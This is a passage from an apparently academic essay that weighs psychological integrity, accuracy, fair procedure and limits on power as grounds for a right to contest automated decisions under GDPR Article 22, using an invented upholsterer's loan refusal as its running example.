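The better machine meets two of the arguments from dignity but not the third. It takes account of the upholsterer's hospital stay, so it treats her as an individual in much the same sense as a loan officer could. It changes its answer when she gives it good reason to, so she is not a mere object of its calculations. But she doesn't get recognition, because however good the reply, nobody has understood her situation or taken responsibility for refusing her. The lack of recognition might be decisive in a criminal court. For a loan of €8,000, the value of recognition has to outweigh the harm of the extra wrongful refusals that a human reviewer would make, and the people wrongly refused might prefer the money.

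The bank could try to provide both by having an officer read, adopt and sign the program's review. But an officer who can overrule the program will bring back some of the human errors, and one who can't is only signing a decision that nobody at the bank has made.

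## The argument from psychological integrity

A bank could give the upholsterer good advice and hear her out, yet she might still lie awake for weeks after the refusal, stop opening her post and come to believe that nobody should trust her with money. If the right to contest rests on psychological integrity, these effects are themselves what she can complain about. If it rests on autonomy, they matter when they disrupt her plans, and if it rests on dignity, they are at most a sign that something else went wrong.

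Nobody seems to have argued in full that psychological integrity grounds a right to contest automated decisions or to have a human review them. The philosophers and lawyers who developed the concept were thinking mostly of brain stimulation, forced medication and brainwashing. Their work supplies premises for such an argument, but not all of them apply to a loan refusal.

### From the body to the mind

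Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, start with an intruder who enters your bedroom at night and injects you with a tiny amount of sterile salt water. You sleep through it and never feel an effect. The intruder has still wronged you, and more seriously than by just entering the room. This suggests that people have a right against significant interference with their bodies even when it does them no harm.

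Douglas and Forsberg give three reasons for a legal right over the mind to match the one over the body. One appeals to the intuition that a barista who slips a mild antidepressant into a gloomy customer's coffee seems to do something worse, or at least differently wrong, than one who slips a mild asthma drug to a wheezy customer, although both drugs enter the body by the same route and both help. Another appeals to consistency, since whatever justifies the right over the body, such as owning oneself or needing control over one's life, seems to apply to the mind at least as well.

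The last reason is that technology has weakened some old objections. People used to think that nobody could interfere with another person's mind, or that anyone who tried would have to touch the body and so break an existing law. But a housemate could now reduce the pain in your sore leg by holding a magnet just above your scalp, without touching you. Douglas and Forsberg develop these reasons without endorsing them, and say they are not at all convinced that the case succeeds.

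It is hard to say which effects on a person's mind infringe a right, since people affect one another's minds constantly. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) repeats an example from the ethics literature in which a loved one sincerely tells you that you are a disappointment. The remark may be devastating, but hardly anyone thinks it infringes a right.

The bioethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno would protect people only from interference that acts directly on the brain's signals and causes physical or psychological harm. Ligthart objects that this leaves out secretly using an electric current to make someone happier. It also leaves out threats and defamation, which European judges already treat as possible infringements. In *The Nascent Right to Psychological Integrity and Mental Self-Determination*, the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz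 (2020) describes a "slowly emerging" human right that protects beliefs and moods as well as the unconscious mechanisms beneath them. According to Ligthart, Bublitz holds that only substantial changes infringe the right, but that these can include improvements the person never agreed to.

Other writers focus more on how the effect is produced. Ratoff, whom Ligthart quotes, defends a right to form one's attitudes in light of "overt reasons", reasons that don't bypass one's awareness. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), Thomas Douglas now holds that an interference must alter mental states significantly and work through processes insensitive to reasons. Subliminal images and loot boxes (random prizes in some computer games) can qualify, but a persuasive argument doesn't, however much it changes someone's mind.

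These accounts make it hard to apply the right to a refusal letter. The upholsterer reads that the bank won't lend her €8,000, understands what this means for her business and feels dreadful. Her distress is a response to a fact that is bad for her, so the letter has affected her in an ordinary way that Ratoff and Douglas permit. Ligthart's own proposal is more promising. It is a right against significant mental interference by any means, so a letter could infringe it if the effect was serious enough. The means and the harm matter only to whether the interference is justifiable.

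### How serious the effect must be

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". Its more detailed provisions concern medicine and biology, such as consent to treatment and a ban on reproductive cloning. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so a person couldn't simply sue a private bank under Article 3. A court might still use the article to interpret the GDPR.

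The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention mental integrity. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has read protection of mental integrity into Article 8, on respect for private life. Three of its judgments show how far this protection goes, and the applicant lost the private-life claim in all three.

In *Botta v Italy* (1998), a disabled man complained that the private beaches at a resort had no ramps or lavatories he could use, and that the state hadn't made the owners provide them. The Court accepted that private life includes psychological integrity and that a state may have to protect it against private businesses. But it found that access to a beach on holiday, far from home, was not directly enough linked to his private life.

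*Bensaid v United Kingdom* (2001) concerned an Algerian with schizophrenia whom the British government wanted to remove to Algeria, where treatment would be harder to get. The Court called mental health a crucial part of private life, but added that not every measure that harms someone's integrity interferes with the right to respect for private life. It found the risk of a relapse too speculative.

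In *Denisov v Ukraine* (2018), a judge was dismissed as president of a court of appeal but remained an ordinary judge. The Court held that such a dismissal can fall under Article 8 either because the reasons for it concern private life or because of its consequences. Someone who relies on the consequences must produce evidence that they were very serious. Denisov hadn't, so his complaint about the dismissal's effect on his life failed. But his complaint about how the authorities had decided succeeded under Article 6, on fair trial, because the bodies that handled the dismissal lacked independence and impartiality.

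The Court is much stricter about interference with the body than with the mind. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) point out in *The Right to Personal Integrity* that police interfere with Article 8 rights when they take a mouth swab without consent, even though the swab is quick and usually painless. A law that makes people wear seatbelts does not interfere with those rights. The effects on someone's integrity must be "sufficiently adverse", and the Court has not yet worked out what this means for the mind. But it has accepted that bullying at school, a well-founded fear of violence and defamation in the press can all qualify.

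By these standards, the consequences of being refused an €8,000 loan would almost certainly be too slight. If the bank had refused because of the payments to a clinic, its reasons would concern her private life, and her case would look stronger by analogy with *Denisov*. But she would then be objecting to the use of her health data, regardless of its effect on her mind.

### The argument put together

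From these materials one can reconstruct an argument that none of the writers has made:

1. People have a claim that others not interfere seriously with their minds, unless they consent or there is a good enough justification.
2. Some automated decisions interfere seriously with people's minds.
3. A chance to contest the decision, or human intervention in it, prevents the interference or repairs it.
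4. So people who face such decisions have a claim to contest them or to obtain human intervention.

Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion applies only to decisions that do serious damage, which are a small part of the decisions Article 22 covers. It would also apply to human decisions that do the same damage.

The clearest case of an automated decision interfering with a mind comes from medicine. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas et al., 2024) describes a woman whose depression had not responded to several antidepressant treatments. Doctors implanted a device in her brain that detects activity associated with her symptoms and stimulates certain regions when that activity crosses a threshold. Her symptoms improved substantially, and the improvement lasted.

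Each burst of current from the implant is a decision that a machine makes about the patient, and it changes her mental state without giving her anything to think over. She agreed to the implant, so nobody has wronged her. But if it began to stimulate at the wrong moments, she would have an overwhelming claim to have someone who can adjust it do so at once. Here psychological integrity supports human intervention on its own. It supports an appeal much less, because her first need is to make the stimulation stop, and a switch of her own might do that better than a reviewer.

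Tesink and colleagues also discuss the extended mind thesis, on which things outside the skull can be parts of a person's mind. The standard example is Otto, who has a poor memory and relies on a notebook as other people rely on what they remember. If the thesis is true, tearing a page out of the notebook may infringe Otto's mental integrity, just as tampering with his brain would. Tesink and colleagues don't argue for the thesis, and philosophers disagree about how closely a person must interact with an object before it counts as part of their mind.

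On this thesis, some ordinary automated decisions would interfere with people's minds. Suppose the upholsterer keeps her measurements, appointments and half-finished designs in an online account that she consults all day, and a fraud filter locks her out. Contesting the decision would be the right remedy, because reopening the account would give her back what she had lost. The bank's file on her is different, because she doesn't think with it and has probably never seen it.

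### Distress and helplessness

Most automated decisions affect people's minds only when they learn the outcome, and learning it can do great harm. The Dutch benefits affair and Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which agencies wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people, left some of them desperate. But it is hard to connect this harm with the automation. The upholsterer would be just as short of €8,000 if a loan officer had refused her, and a mistaken demand for money is frightening whether a person or a machine sends it.

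Automation may add a feeling of helplessness. She has nobody to ask, doesn't know what would change the answer and can't tell whether anyone would notice an objection. Many human bureaucracies produce the same feeling. Still, a chance to contest the decision addresses helplessness directly, so it is a better remedy for this harm than for any other psychological harm that automated scoring might cause.

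The harm may not be serious enough, however. Douglas and Forsberg cite guidance for prosecutors in England, under which psychological harm can count as actual bodily harm only if it goes beyond "mere emotions such as fear, distress or panic" and amounts to a recognisable psychiatric illness, supported by medical evidence. A civil right could set a lower threshold, but any threshold high enough to exclude ordinary disappointment would also exclude most refused borrowers. Those who met it would often already be unwell. The bank would have to hear an appeal from a customer with severe depression but could ignore the same appeal from a customer in good mental health. To obtain a review, the first customer would have to prove her illness, and so give the bank the kind of information she may least want it to have.

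Defenders can avoid this by treating the right as a precaution. Douglas and Forsberg mention a similar idea about the body. Bodily interference tends to reduce people's autonomy, so a general right against it may be the best protection even if some instances do no damage. A legislature could likewise let everyone contest certain decisions because a few people in every thousand would otherwise come to serious harm. That is a respectable reason for a law, but only if appeals are a good precaution. A free telephone line with trained counsellors might prevent more breakdowns than an appeals department would, without changing any refusals. Anyone who thinks the bank would still owe the upholsterer an answer must have a reason other than her mental health.

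Banks don't mean to distress anybody, and some philosophers think this matters. Birks and Buyx argue that forcing an offender to undergo brain stimulation may be worse than imprisonment with equally bad effects on the mind, because only the stimulation is meant to change the offender's mental states. Ligthart doubts that the legal right should depend on intention, because people who became depressed as a side effect of compulsory medication would then have no protection. On Ligthart's view, the upholsterer's distress could count even though nobody intended it, but the bank could try to justify it by citing a legitimate aim, such as not lending to people who can't repay.

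### Changing to suit the score

Someone who expects a program to assess her may change long before the assessment happens. To keep her bank statement tidy, the upholsterer might turn down irregular but interesting commissions, pay the clinic in cash and give up the idea of a second workshop. After ten years of this, she could be a rather different person.

Whether the bank has interfered with her mind depends partly on how the change came about. If the bank publishes its rule and she decides to comply, she is responding to a reason, much as a driver responds to a speed limit. If it keeps the rule secret, she is still responding to reasons, although she has had to guess at some of them. Neither case resembles showing her a hidden image or drugging her coffee. If a defender counts her ten years of adaptation as interference only because the effect is large, then schools and employers interfere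 with minds on a far greater scale.

The case is stronger if the lender influences her without her noticing. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, describes "hypernudges", which are choices that a program keeps rearranging according to the biases it has detected in each user. Faraoni borrows the philosopher Daniel Susser's image of a cafeteria whose layout changes for every person who walks in. Because such methods can exploit weaknesses that people don't know they have, Faraoni argues for a right to mental self-determination. A lending app could use them to steer borrowers towards a more expensive loan, which would plausibly interfere with their minds. But the victims would be people who got a loan, so an appeal against refusals would not help them.

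Concern about conformity also brings psychological integrity into conflict with autonomy. Advice on how to qualify next year helps the upholsterer plan, but she also learns from it exactly what to conform to, and the more reliable the advice is, the stronger the pressure to follow it. Someone who took this danger seriously would want lenders to judge people on fewer aspects of their lives. An appeal could help with that only if applicants could use it to challenge the criteria themselves.

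### Guessing what is in a mind

Suppose the bank's model classifies the upholsterer as impulsive because her bank statement shows many online purchases made at two in the morning. The model has inferred something about her mind from her spending. Kellmeyer, in *‘Neurorights’*, expects that systems combining data about people's bodies, behaviour and lives could become good at inferring mental states and predicting consumers' choices.

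Writers disagree about whether such guesses touch mental integrity. *On Neurorights* gives two rival definitions. Under Ienca and Andorno's, the right protects people from harmful manipulation of their mental activity, so a guess that changes nothing falls outside it. Andrea Lavazza defines mental integrity as a person's mastery of their mental states and brain data, so nobody may even read them without consent. *Privacy 6.0* (2026) examines the related idea that privacy itself is a form of mental integrity. By contrast, *The Right to Mental Privacy* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025) discusses technologies that give insight into minds separately from those that change them.

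Keeping the two separate seems right in the loan case. The word "impulsive" in a file doesn't affect the upholsterer's mind. She may object to the prying, but she could object just as much if the bank had approved the loan. Human intervention makes the intrusion slightly worse, because an employee also reads about her supposed impulsiveness. A ban on such inferences would help her more. If the inference is false, she also needs a chance to correct it, perhaps by explaining that she was shopping at two in the morning because she couldn't sleep in hospital.

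### The incomputable self

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher of technology, has a subtler account of what a profile can do to someone. In a 2019 article on privacy and machine learning, she calls the self "incomputable". Programs can compute things about people in many ways, each depending on choices about what to record and what to predict, so no single result is the definitive account of the person. People also work out who they are partly in response to how others see them. If lenders, insurers and landlords all rely on one profile of the upholsterer, she has less room to become anyone else.

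The invented scoring rule for her loan shows how much such choices can matter. It counted only last year's income, which left her with 25 points when she needed 30. If the bank had instead used her average income over five years, four at €28,000 and one at €21,000, the average of €26,600 would have earned her 53.2 points at two points per €1,000. After the same 17 points of deductions, she would have had 36.2 points and got the loan, even with the false debt still on file. Averaging the income would also have made her business look like a sound one that had a bad year, rather than a failing one.

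Hildebrandt's remedy is "agonistic" machine learning. Organisations that base decisions on machine-learning models should try out different ways of turning the same person into data, and people should be able to dispute the way they chose. This comes closer to a right to contest than anything in the literature on mental integrity. It would let the upholsterer challenge how the bank describes her even when every figure is correct. The remedy doesn't obviously require a human reviewer, since a program could calculate her score on both kinds of income and let her argue for one of them.

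It is less clear that the argument is about psychological integrity. Hildebrandt presents it as an argument about privacy and identity, and *The Negative Dimension* (2026), which deals with brain stimulation for offenders, also treats personal identity as a matter for separate rights. The profile has affected the upholsterer's mind if she begins to see herself as a failure because every lender does, but Hildebrandt's complaint would be much the same if she shrugged it off and only her credit were affected. The Strasbourg Court has held that defamatory articles and sexual photographs in the press harmed a person's psychological integrity, but a score that only a bureau and a few lenders see is much less public.

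### What a reviewer could repair

Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading*, suggests that when programs make medical decisions, a health professional who intervenes could bring back empathy and trust, make patients feel less like numbers, and check whether the result suits the particular patient. Empathy affects how well treatment works. However, Van Kolfschooten doubts that this last check would be reliable. In a study by Jabbour and others, clinicians found it very difficult to recognise biased models even when given explanations of the models' results.

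A reviewer at a bank has fewer opportunities to comfort anyone, and will probably write to the upholsterer some weeks later without having met her. She will be relieved if she gets the loan, but if the bank confirms the refusal, she will be disappointed a second time after weeks of hoping. A careful answer might still make her feel less helpless, because it shows that her objection reached someone. It would take experiments to find out whether the answer has to come from a person to have this effect.

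Reviews also come late. By the time anyone reads a claimant's objection, she has already lost sleep, and reversing the refusal won't undo that. For people in real danger, what happens while they wait may matter more than the review. A benefits agency that stopped collecting a disputed debt until someone had looked into it would probably protect more people from serious harm than one that reviewed every case thoroughly but sent in the bailiffs meanwhile.

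### Autonomy, health or a value of its own

Arguments from psychological integrity have so far relied heavily on other values, and some philosophers suspect that they always will. In *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, Zohny and colleagues (2023) find that the most plausible objection to devices that change the mind directly is that such devices bypass a person's ability to assess influences rationally. That ability belongs to autonomy, which philosophers have studied much more thoroughly. Zohny and colleagues see this as a reason to drop mental integrity altogether, but hesitate because the term may help people notice one particular way of losing autonomy. *Law, neuroscience, and authenticity by design* similarly treats mental integrity as one dimension of "cognitive autonomy".

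The Journal of Medical Ethics (2024) published a symposium on the right to mental integrity, which includes the paper by Tesink and colleagues. In their contribution, Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel rethink the concept. Wajnerman-Paz and colleagues object that if mental integrity means control over one's mental states, it can't be distinguished from autonomy. They look to healthcare for a better definition, which separates it from autonomy but brings it close to mental health. Zuk argues that mental integrity can't rest on autonomy, because people who aren't autonomous have it too, and bases it on simpler capacities for feeling, thinking and willing. A carer who terrifies someone with advanced dementia damages that person's mind, even though the person can no longer live by their own reasons. Zuk's view could also explain why, according to recital 71, solely automated decisions should not concern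 a child, even one too young to have an opinion about them.

The antidepressant in the coffee is a good reason not to reduce mental integrity to mental health, since the customer feels better for it. The housemate with the magnet is a problem for reducing it to either mental health or autonomy. You wake up in less pain and at least as able to run your life as before, yet the housemate did something wrong. One could reply that autonomy includes deciding what happens in one's own head, but this stretches autonomy to include mental integrity, and the disagreement is then mostly about words.

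There is a fair case, then, for treating psychological integrity as a separate value. But the supporting examples all involve someone bypassing the person to act directly on their mind, with a drug or a magnet, and a loan refusal doesn't do that. To count the refusal as a violation, a defender has to treat distress, conformity, prying or labelling as interference. People can already object to distress on grounds of health, to conformity on grounds of autonomy, to prying on grounds of privacy and to labelling on grounds of identity. Defining psychological integrity more narrowly, to keep it distinct from these other values, makes it less relevant to the upholsterer's case.

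The comparison with the body supports the same conclusion. Van Kolfschooten considers whether patients could derive a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions from their right to physical integrity. The right to physical integrity lets them refuse an operation by an autonomous robot or a partly automated diagnosis. But it doesn't give them a right to human intervention or access to treatment without AI, so a patient with no alternative can refuse only by going untreated. Partly for this reason, van Kolfschooten proposes a reading of Article 22 that would strengthen patients' rights.

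Even the right to bodily integrity, which is much better established than its mental counterpart, mainly lets people refuse interference. It doesn't settle how others must answer them. A mental right on the same model would allow the upholsterer to refuse brain stimulation, but it wouldn't oblige the bank to read her letter.

### The applicant who never finds out

An applicant who is correctly refused a loan may suffer just as much as one who is refused by mistake. Psychological integrity therefore gives no reason to treat the two cases differently. It supports sending both applicants a considerate letter, but it supports offering a review only if reviews relieve more distress than they prolong.

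The argument from psychological integrity has a strange implication for the loan officer who signs two hundred letters without reading them. If applicants feel better for seeing a person's name, that comfort counts in favour of the signature under this argument, but not under the arguments from autonomy or dignity. A defender can reply that applicants will lose the comfort if they discover that nobody opened their file, but most will never discover it.

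The better machine does well on this argument. It answers the upholsterer's letter quickly, takes her hospital stay into account and tells her the status of her case, which is about as much as correspondence can do to counter helplessness. Only evidence that people suffer serious harm when they can't reach a human, rather than mere unease about machines, would change this conclusion.

The hardest case is the applicant who assumes that a person read her form and, once refused, borrows from her brother. She is calm, but the example of the sleeper injected with salt water shows that a person can have a complaint about an interference she doesn't notice. The intruder, however, did something to the sleeper's body. The bank has done nothing to this woman's mind except leave her with a slightly false impression, and if that were a serious interference, many ordinary polite remarks would be too.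 If the bank's model marked her as impulsive, she does have a complaint about prying, but reviewing the refusal wouldn't settle it.

A defender could still give her the right as a precaution, because other applicants need it and the bank can't tell in advance who they are. But she can use it only if the bank tells her that a program refused her. Learning this might upset her more than the refusal did, and someone who cared only about her peace of mind would leave that fact out of the letter.

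## Arguments from accuracy, fair procedure and limits on power

Many people would defend a right to contest automated decisions by appealing to accuracy, fair procedure or limits on power, without mentioning autonomy, dignity or mental integrity. These arguments are attractive partly because they don't require a theory of what makes a person special.

### How many errors an appeal corrects

According to the argument from accuracy, people should be able to contest decisions because review catches mistakes. The number it catches depends on both who contests the decisions and who reviews them.

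In an invented example, a bank's program refuses 10,000 applicants in a year, and 800 of the refusals are wrong. A quarter of the wrongly refused applicants contest the decision, as do 5 per cent of the correctly refused ones. The reviewer reverses 70 per cent of the contested refusals that were wrong and, by mistake, 10 per cent of those that were correct.

So 200 of the 800 wrongly refused people write to the bank, and 140 of them get their loans. Of the 9,200 people the bank was right to refuse, 460 write, and 46 get loans they shouldn't have. The review cuts the bank's errors from 800 to 706, of which 660 are wrong refusals that still stand and 46 are new wrong approvals. But 600 of the 660 people still wrongly refused never contested.

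Each row below changes the example in one respect.

| What changes | Wrong refusals corrected | Errors introduced | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 | 46 | 94 fewer |
| The reviewer never makes a mistake | 200 | 0 | 200 fewer |
| The reviewer reverses 50% of wrong refusals and 25% of correct ones | 100 | 115 | 15 more |
| Half of the wrongly refused contest | 280 | 46 | 234 fewer |
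| Both groups contest at the same rate, 10% | 56 | 92 | 36 more |
| Everyone contests | 560 | 920 | 360 more |
| The model improves, so that only 200 refusals are wrong | 35 | 49 | 14 more |
| A program reviews, reversing 85% of wrong refusals and 5% of correct ones | 170 | 23 | 147 fewer |

Doubling the share of wrongly refused people who contest does more good than making the reviewer perfect. Someone who cares about accuracy should therefore tell people they can contest, and make contesting easy, before paying for better reviewers. But this only works if the extra challenges come mainly from people with a good case. If the bank automatically sent every refusal to the same reviewer, it would end up with more errors than before, because correct refusals far outnumber wrong ones and the reviewer would overturn a tenth of the correct ones.

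The last two rows show how the right can lapse. Once the model makes few enough mistakes, the same human reviewer does more harm than good. And if a program reviews better than a person, requiring a person means that 30 more people are wrongly refused and 23 more get loans they can't repay. Accuracy then no longer justifies a right to human intervention. It still justifies a right to contest, because the reviewing program still relies on people to point out what the model missed, but only as long as contests reduce errors.

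These totals count every error equally, but banks and applicants are unlikely to agree on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If a loan to someone who can't repay it does more than about three times the harm of a wrongful refusal, the 46 new errors outweigh the 140 corrections.

### Which refusals are wrong

The example assumed that 800 refusals were wrong, but Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish two senses in which a refusal can be wrong in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A refusal is *normatively* contestable if the applicant would have repaid, and *epistemically* contestable if it departs from the bank's own standard, given the true facts about the applicant.

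For the second definition, let *p(x)* be the true probability that someone with features *x* repays, and let *τ* be the bank's cut-off. The correct decision is to lend if *p(x)* is above *τ*. But the bank has only an estimate of *p(x)*, from a model that may be faulty and a record that may contain mistakes. If the estimate is below *τ* when *p(x)* is above it, the applicant has epistemic grounds to contest.

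The two definitions can give very different counts of wrong refusals. Suppose 400 new applicants resemble the self-employed borrowers described earlier, and 30 per cent of them would default. A bank that refuses anyone with a risk above 20 per cent will refuse all 400, although 280 would have repaid. Those 280 refusals are all wrong under the first definition, but none is wrong under the second. Nobody can identify the 280 in advance, so no bank could honour a right to have every such refusal reversed.

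Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a bank, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. One is a mistake in the record, such as the upholsterer's false debt. Another is relevant information that the model had no input for, such as her hospital stay. They argue that using more evidence should never increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker uses it as well as possible. Reviewers won't always do so, and the bank may not know how much weight to give a hospital stay.

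The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as a random starting point, so a bank could have ended up with a different model that performed just as well. If it trained 100 of these and 65 refused the upholsterer while 35 approved her, at least 35 would be wrong about her, whatever the truth. A model picked at random from the 100 would have at least a 35 per cent chance of misjudging her case. She could fairly say that her refusal was partly luck. But this is a weaker ground for contesting the refusal than a false debt, because most of the models still refuse her.

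Standard explanations don't provide any of this evidence. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved her chances, which sounds absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict with common sense shows, at most, that the model is wrong about somebody similar to her, and the model could still be right about her.

They deliberately leave out ethical objections. If payments to a clinic do predict default, a refusal based on them can be epistemically correct, and the upholsterer would need another ground for complaint. They also assume that both sides want the right answer, and do not say who should supply the evidence when the bank does not want to find its mistake.

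### A right to a better machine

Huq doubts that individual appeals are a good way to correct errors. Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman who lost a job because of a namesake's drugs charge, was also refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check. She got the mistake corrected only because one official looked into it. Huq points out that "Elizabeth Taylors", people whose claims the agency correctly denied, would also use the human review that her case seems to call for, and would sometimes win. Money, education and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. In the table, review does harm even when both groups contest at the same rate.

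Huq borrows the term "undue process" for a safeguard that makes a system worse overall. In two studies of probation officers, overriding a risk score made predictions less accurate. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) is similarly puzzled that lawmakers keep demanding a human in the loop despite considerable evidence that automation works in fields such as health care and finance.

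This evidence is a good reason not to let officials overrule a model on a hunch. It is less relevant when a reviewer has a letter from the upholsterer's lender showing that she owes €3,000. Checking a document is much easier than predicting someone's behaviour, so the argument from accuracy is strongest when people contest facts that the bank can check.

Huq also considers a narrower right that would allow only people just short of the cut-off to appeal. The upholsterer, who had 25 of the 30 points she needed, might qualify. But the rules often specify in advance which facts count, and in that case nothing she adds can change the decision. If hospital stays do matter, Huq would rather have the model include them for everyone than make an exception for people who appeal.

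Because of this preference for fixing the model, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the model must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. Huq offers this proposal tentatively and leaves open what equality, privacy and due process would add.

The proposal would do more than appeals for the 600 people in the example who never contested, but less for someone who can prove a mistake. Huq thinks the main question about Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, and that an error in her case doesn't by itself show that anyone wronged her. Huq compares this to criminal trials, whose standard of proof allows for some wrongful convictions. But courts still hear appeals from people who say they are innocent. Accepting that a system will make some mistakes is different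 from refusing to correct one that somebody has pointed out. Even with an excellent model, the bank will turn down the upholsterer if its data lists a debt she doesn't have.

### Whether fair procedure is a ground of its own

In American constitutional law, due process is what the government owes people before taking something important from them. It usually includes notice, reasons, a chance to reply and an impartial decision-maker. The lecture slides *contestability and law* recount the case of John Kelly, whose welfare payments New York City stopped without a full hearing. The Supreme Court ruled in Kelly's favor in 1970. The rule binds governments, not private lenders, so anyone who wants the same protection for the upholsterer has to show that a bank's power over her is similar enough to a government's.

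In *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, Bayamlioğlu reads Article 22 as a due process provision with the right to contest as its core remedy. How much a company must disclose then depends on what people need to challenge its decisions. Bayamlioğlu would add a second layer of protection when the model is too complex for an ordinary person to understand or the company has a legitimate interest in secrecy. This layer would include designs that are easier to interpret, oversight by institutions and technical scrutiny of the algorithm.

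American proposals for regulating AI have mostly focused on whole systems, often before anyone uses them. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right as well, modelled on due process but adapted to AI. Combining appeals and audits makes more sense than choosing between them. An auditor with 10,000 files can discover that the bank underrates self-employed people, which the upholsterer could never show alone, but the auditor has no way of knowing that she was in hospital. Huq concedes that individual challenges can help reveal faults in the system.

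Due process can't fully ground a right to contest automated decisions, because it needs a justification of its own. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Huq cites, found that in a leading 1976 case the Supreme Court valued procedure only for making decisions more accurate. If that is its only value, fair procedure adds nothing to the argument from accuracy and fails if that argument fails. Mashaw also says that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that taking away the chance to do this denies their self-worth. On this account, fair procedure is justified by something close to dignity.

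A right to contest might also rest on legitimacy. Lawrence Solum argues that people have a right to participate that doesn't reduce to accuracy or cost, because participation makes the system legitimate for those who have to live with its rulings. Huq objects that legislatures constantly change people's rights without hearing each of them, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the laws illegitimate. That is a fair reply to the claim that everybody must have a say in everything, but it is weaker when an institution applies a rule to one person's particular circumstances, as the bank does with its scoring rule.

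Impartiality is the best case for treating procedure as a separate ground. Denisov, the dismissed Ukrainian court president, won his complaint about the bodies that handled his case because they lacked independence, which is a defect whether or not they reached the right result. Suppose a bank let an employee review complaints about a model when the employee's bonus depended on the model's success. Biased reviewers do make more mistakes, but the upholsterer could object even if this one made none, because someone with a stake in the result controlled it. That is already partly a complaint about power.

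### Power that has to answer

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, hold that freedom requires a good measure of autonomy and the absence of domination, which is power that nobody holds to account. They give the example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. Even though he gives it, she is not free, because her vote depends on his goodwill.

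The argument for a right to contest then runs as follows:

1. People are unfree if others can interfere with important parts of their lives at will, even if those others behave well.
2. Institutions that make automated decisions about credit, work or benefits have this kind of power when people depend on them and can't make them answer for what they do.
3. An effective right to contest makes them answer.
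4. So people who depend on such institutions should have that right.

Rubel and colleagues apply the idea to American teachers whose employers rated them with a program called EVAAS. The program had no independent oversight, its results were fragile, and nobody could reproduce them. The teachers could challenge a rating only in court, which costs more than most individuals can afford. Rubel and colleagues count this as domination.

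They reach the opposite conclusion about Eric Loomis, partly because he would probably have received the same sentence without the risk score. That reason fits badly with their own example, since the wife would also have voted without her husband's veto. A better reason is that Loomis could appeal, which made the judge who sentenced him accountable to a higher court that had to consider his objection and give reasons for rejecting it.

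How far a bank dominates the upholsterer depends on her alternatives. If ten lenders judge applicants in different ways, none has much power over her, but if they all buy their scores from one bureau, that bureau can shut her out of borrowing. Automation in itself matters less, because a loan officer who can refuse people on a whim also dominates them, and a program at least applies the same rule to everyone. But whoever controls the program can raise the cut-off from 30 points to 32 overnight and change the prospects of thousands of people, few of whom will find out.

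This ground requires more of the reviewer than Article 22 does. A bank employee who reviews the bank's decision is rather like the obliging husband, because the person contesting it still depends on the goodwill of the party with power over her. To reduce domination, the right must include access to an independent body, such as an ombudsman, a regulator or an affordable court. The bank's first reply could come from a program, as long as she can then take the matter to such a body.

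Huq shares the worry about power but thinks it takes "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct the imbalance by filing appeals. Half a century of procedural rights in American criminal justice has not made defendants the equals of prosecutors. Huq would rather break up concentrations of power directly. Huq is probably right about the balance of power in society, but the upholsterer might reasonably want a way to hold her own bank accountable in the meantime.

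People can also contest decisions as a group. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, an article in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, calls for several kinds of group rights to contest AI systems. An association of self-employed borrowers could challenge the rule that counts only last year's income, and could collect the repayment figures that no single applicant has. The upholsterer would also not need to understand the model herself. Seth Lazar's view that the public must be able to check how others use power over it also supports such a right.

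Limiting power is one reason to require human involvement that doesn't depend on the quality of human judgment. Huq observes that full automation makes power easier to use, so requiring a human slows its use. A benefits agency whose officials must spend an hour on each file before demanding repayment can't send out 10,000 demands in a weekend. That delay may be valuable in debt collection, but in lending it would mostly mean that fewer people got loans.

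### Contesting without a human reviewer

Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines the reasons for Article 22, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl would involve people "before, after, and above" the loop as well as in it, and offer other ways to frame and contest decisions. For a lender, that could mean consulting borrowers about the criteria beforehand, hearing complaints afterwards and having a regulator supervise the whole system.

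Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, support human intervention more as a way to stop organisations from handing their responsibilities over to software (the Commission's aim in 1992) than as a way to give people influence over decisions (its aim in 1990). They see it mainly as a duty of the organisation, which has to show that its reviewers make decisions fairer or more accurate.

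The bank would do this in a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky processing. Lazcoz and de Hert argue that one decision can't show whether a reviewer is thinking independently. A reviewer may agree with the score out of deference or good judgment, and only a pattern across many cases can show which. If the assessment finds that officers simply pass on the scores, the bank must redesign the process. If no redesign helps, its decisions count as solely automated, and Article 22 prohibits them unless an exception applies.

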